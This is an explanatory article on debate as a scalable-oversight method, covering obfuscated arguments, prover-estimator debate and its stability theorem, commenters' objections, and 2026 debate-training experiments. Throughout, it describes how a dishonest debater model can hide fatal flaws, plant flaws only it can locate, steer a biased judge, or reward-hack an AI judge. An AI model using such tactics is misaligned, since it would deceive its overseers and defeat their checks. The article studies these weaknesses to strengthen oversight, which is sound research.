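The reduction in checking depends on the opponent picking the flawed subclaim every time. If the error is in the third subclaim and the opponent disputes the fourth, the debate moves into a correct part of the argument and the false answer wins. The original proof by Irving and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

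### Disputing how the parts fit

An opponent that can dispute only the subclaims cannot challenge split C of the budget, where every part is true. In an example from an online discussion of debate, one player claims that 2 + 2 = 4 and gives three subclaims: 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3, and 1 + 3 = 4. All three are true, but they support the answer only because taking 1 from one number and adding it to the other leaves the total unchanged, and that rule is not among the subclaims.

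A player who wanted to defend 5 could use the same form, with the subclaims 2 + 0 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, and 2 + 3 = 5. All three are also true, so an opponent who disputes any of them loses. The mistake is in the glue claim, because adding 1 to one number and nothing to the other does change the total.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a rule that lets the opposing model challenge the split. Every round includes an extra question about which answer is better given the subclaims. The opponent can pick that question instead of a subclaim, and the debate then turns to whether the subclaims support the answer.

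Another of their rules covers words that change meaning, such as "price" in split A. The system saves a copy of the debater each time the debater makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. Suppose the opponent asks the copy whether the 27,000 includes tax. Answering no would contradict the next step, and answering yes would contradict the quotation. The copy can't choose the more convenient reply because it has no access to the later debate.

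In the original 2 + 2 example, the other player argues that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which of the first player's subclaims is wrong, this player replies that the mistake must be somewhere in a long argument. If the debate turns to the false argument instead, the player can defend 2 + 3 = 6 by claiming that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever.

A judge could require each player to name the part they dispute. But an honest opponent can also lose under that rule, because it may detect that an answer is wrong without being able to identify which part is wrong.

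### When nobody can find the false part

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to block several dishonest tactics, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they couldn't find a way to block it.

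As far as the researchers could tell, the tactic worked for every physics question they studied, including problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They give examples but no success rate, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. So the experiments show that people can produce such arguments, but not how often those arguments would fool a well-informed judge.

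The debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both claims the same way. After enough rounds, the argument contains a false claim, but the debater doesn't know which claim it is.

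A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be a false statement and A a statement with an even chance of being true. The debater defends F with two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split both claims again with new statements, which gives four claims with exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and still only one is false.

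Suppose a false answer rests on 100 subclaims, and one of them is false. The opponent has good evidence that the answer is wrong, but each subclaim looks 99% likely to be true. Whichever one the opponent disputes, the judge has a 99% chance of finding it correct, in which case the false answer wins. To have a 95% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 95 different subclaims. If the answering model splits every subclaim into another 100 in the same way, a single debate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the error.

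Chen and colleagues' protocol requires the argument to be robust. Random checks work much better on a robust argument because a false answer then needs many false parts. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small or robust enough for a random search to find a flaw.

They also give a simpler example about RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test can prove that such a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could factor the number.

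Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge. The honest debater can explain that factoring is hard, so its failure to find an error in the other side's argument is little evidence that the argument is correct. It was harder to explain what was suspicious about the dishonest physics arguments.

### Honest arguments that look the same

A judge could reject every long argument that would fail if any one part were false. This would exclude all obfuscated arguments, but also many honest ones.

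Suppose a true answer rests on 100 true subclaims. A dishonest opponent can repeat the honest opponent's earlier claim that there is an error somewhere and that each subclaim has a 1% chance of containing it. The judge checks one subclaim and finds it true. That result would occur every time if the argument were honest, and 99% of the time if one of its 100 subclaims were false. If the judge initially thought the answer equally likely to be right or wrong, the judge should now put the chance that it is right at 50.3%. Checking ten different subclaims without finding an error raises that chance only to 52.6%.

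The honest physics arguments in the experiments did have this form. Two of them already had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect of them.

An honest expert can't always give a shorter argument, because the expert may know the answer through concepts and instincts gained from solving many similar problems, and has to turn these into a long series of steps for a layperson. That argument may look nothing like the expert's own reasoning, so a judge can't use the difference to spot a dishonest argument.

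One proposed remedy is to debate whether an argument is obfuscated, but the expert's only evidence may be a sense that the argument's approach makes the problem messy. Another remedy is to have both sides write out their full arguments before the debate and let each quote passages from the other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and recursive debate was meant to handle much longer ones.

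### Giving every subclaim a probability

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the opponent, called the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of finding the false one. The answering model, called the prover, then chooses which subclaim to debate next.

The revised protocol of July 2026 works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
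2. The prover says whether that estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random using those probabilities. A fixed rule then works out whether the main claim would be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference is in the other direction.
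5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the prover gains or loses by the same rule.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Before the first round, the prover can also earn a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first estimate. The stakes then grow by the same factor each round.

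In the earlier example of 100 subclaims, with one split, the stakes grow by a factor of 100 at each stage. The first reward is worth 0.0001, the check in step 4 can change the score by up to 0.01, and the judge's decision can change it by up to 1.

When the answer is false, the estimator gives it no chance of being true and says that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false, with equal chances for each. Every subclaim then has an estimate of 99%. The prover picks one and says the estimate is too low. If the subclaim is true, the prover gains 0.01, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.99. The average gain is

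0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover no longer gains from the flaw, even though nobody has found it. This requires the estimator to give probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims. If it treated the subclaims as independent and gave each a 99% chance of being true, the answer would still have a 37% chance of being true.

A dishonest estimator could say the same thing about a true answer. But every subclaim of a true answer is true, so the prover can pick any of them, say the estimate is too low, and gain 0.01 every time. The estimator would have lost only 0.0001 by agreeing with the true answer.

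| Situation | First reward | Check in step 4 | Judge's decision | Prover's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, estimator agrees | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| True answer, estimator pretends that one subclaim is false | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| False answer, neither side can locate the false subclaim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the prover does better by telling the truth, but only by 0.0001 when the estimator is also honest. Training could easily miss such a small difference.

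### The theorem and its stability condition

How much the prover gains from honesty depends on stability, which measures how much small doubts about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. A split has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each estimate has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more stable split.

When a conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each can add up to certainty that one is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A 5% doubt about each study then leaves at most a 20% doubt that most studies found the drug effective.

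The theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim before reaching the judge.

- **Completeness:** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and all its splits have stability ρ, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but the increase is limited.

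(An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected.)

A prover that answers a fifth of the questions wrongly therefore loses about a fifth of the reward it could have earned. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover can't avoid this loss by offering an unstable argument. But the theorem limits only the average payoff over many questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues' theorem limits the chance of accepting each false answer.

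The protocol's usefulness depends heavily on stability. With one split, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/16 if ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 100. Splitting the argument more gradually doesn't help. If a conclusion needs all of 128 small claims, the prover can halve the argument seven times, with a ρ of 2 for each split. The guaranteed reward is then 1/2⁸, or 1/256, so the protocol offers no real advantage over checking all 128 claims.

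Each round must also have few subclaims. The theorem's limit on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten. An estimator can handle the example with 100 subclaims only because its best reply is simple.

The proof doesn't provide a way to build the estimator either. It starts with equal probabilities and corrects them wherever the prover could tell them from the true ones. Those corrections require the right answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, but developers would still have to find it through training.

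An honest prover also has to know a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that one exists whenever each small claim has enough independent evidence, because a vote among many pieces of evidence can survive a few errors. With this voting method, safety depends on the evidence being independent, but the protocol doesn't check that it is. For example, three documents might say that the equipment price includes tax. If that claim was copied into all three from one mistaken email, they provide no more evidence than a single document.

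The theorem also assumes a trusted rule for working out the main claim from its subclaims. The prover chooses the subclaims but can't invent the rule that connects them to the main claim. In the simpler version that Brown-Cohen and Irving describe, the judge decides whether the estimates for the subclaims fit the estimate for the main claim. A debate in ordinary language would need a similar check, and the judges in Ought's experiment often did it badly.

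### Whether the original examples are solved

In reply to the announcement, Beth Barnes called the technical work impressive but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of the problem. Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the examples from 2020. The difficulty there was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could already stay safe by rejecting both. Barnes added that the stability condition in use at the time ruled out any argument in which errors can build up, including a proof that needs every step.

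Geoffrey Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. The announcement had already said that it didn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving said the next steps were more experiments with people and datasets designed to contain obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

The revised theorem relaxes the condition, since a chain of necessary steps now has a ρ like any other argument. But the reward shrinks so quickly for long chains that Barnes's objection still seems right. The protocol mainly helps with honest arguments that can survive some errors. Barnes accepts that there may be more such arguments than the experiments suggested, since the honest debaters might have been able to rely more on independent lines of evidence.

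Barnes also wants a protocol that can recognise when debaters would know where a flaw was. Mathematicians can quickly tell whether a lemma in the proof of a primality test is correct, so if they find no error, there probably isn't one. They can't do the same for a claim that a huge number has no factors in some range. Prover-estimator debate assesses how stable an argument is, so it doesn't distinguish these two cases.

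Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the example above, the prover could avoid the false subclaim, pick a true one and say that 99% is too low. It would gain 0.01 every time, the same amount an honest prover gains when the estimator pretends to doubt a true answer.

Irving replied that the theory assumes both models have the same knowledge and similar computing power. They could be two copies of one model, with the estimator able to read the prover's reasoning. If the prover is much stronger or very different, the protection fails. This limit is serious for a checker worried about deliberately hidden flaws, because a prover that planted a flaw has information about its location that the estimator may lack.

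Charlie Steiner suggested that the judge might have a consistent bias, such as believing claims that sound positive. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so it could lead the debate to a claim that people misjudge. Irving acknowledged that this is a big problem. Debate can speed up a long series of human judgments, but if those judgments are biased, the result can still be wrong.

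### Experiments with trained debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models for prover-estimator debate. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. A stronger model, standing in for the human judge, decided the final subclaim by majority vote over several attempts. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities. They updated the prover only once for every five estimator updates, because the theory requires the estimator to adapt to the prover.

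Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly improved. With the smallest model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed from its starting point. The 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models did little better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the final subclaim had no direct connection to the one before it, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

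Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach a model, but their results don't establish this. The models were very small by 2026 standards, the judge's verdicts were noisy, and the prover often couldn't write a sensible split. The debates were also short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

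Simpler kinds of debate have worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems, and a language model judge gave the rewards. When a single model trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate each other reduced this problem.

*Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) tested a different way of putting pressure on the judge, in which researchers selected the best-scoring arguments from debates between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The models debated coding, visual reasoning and formal mathematics problems in front of weaker judges. Adding rounds of debate reduced the damage where this selection had started to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Improving the critic along with the model that proposed the answer made no measurable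 difference, so most of the benefit came from having a critic at all.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate helped only when the judge's ability was above a threshold. Pairs that met it included Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash.

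Researchers can measure accuracy on all these tasks because they can check the answers. But a higher average score doesn't show that debate can handle an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Barnes recommends asking whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin. Barnes also favours fewer, deeper experiments with well-trained human judges. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs before developers could rely on it to train very capable systems.
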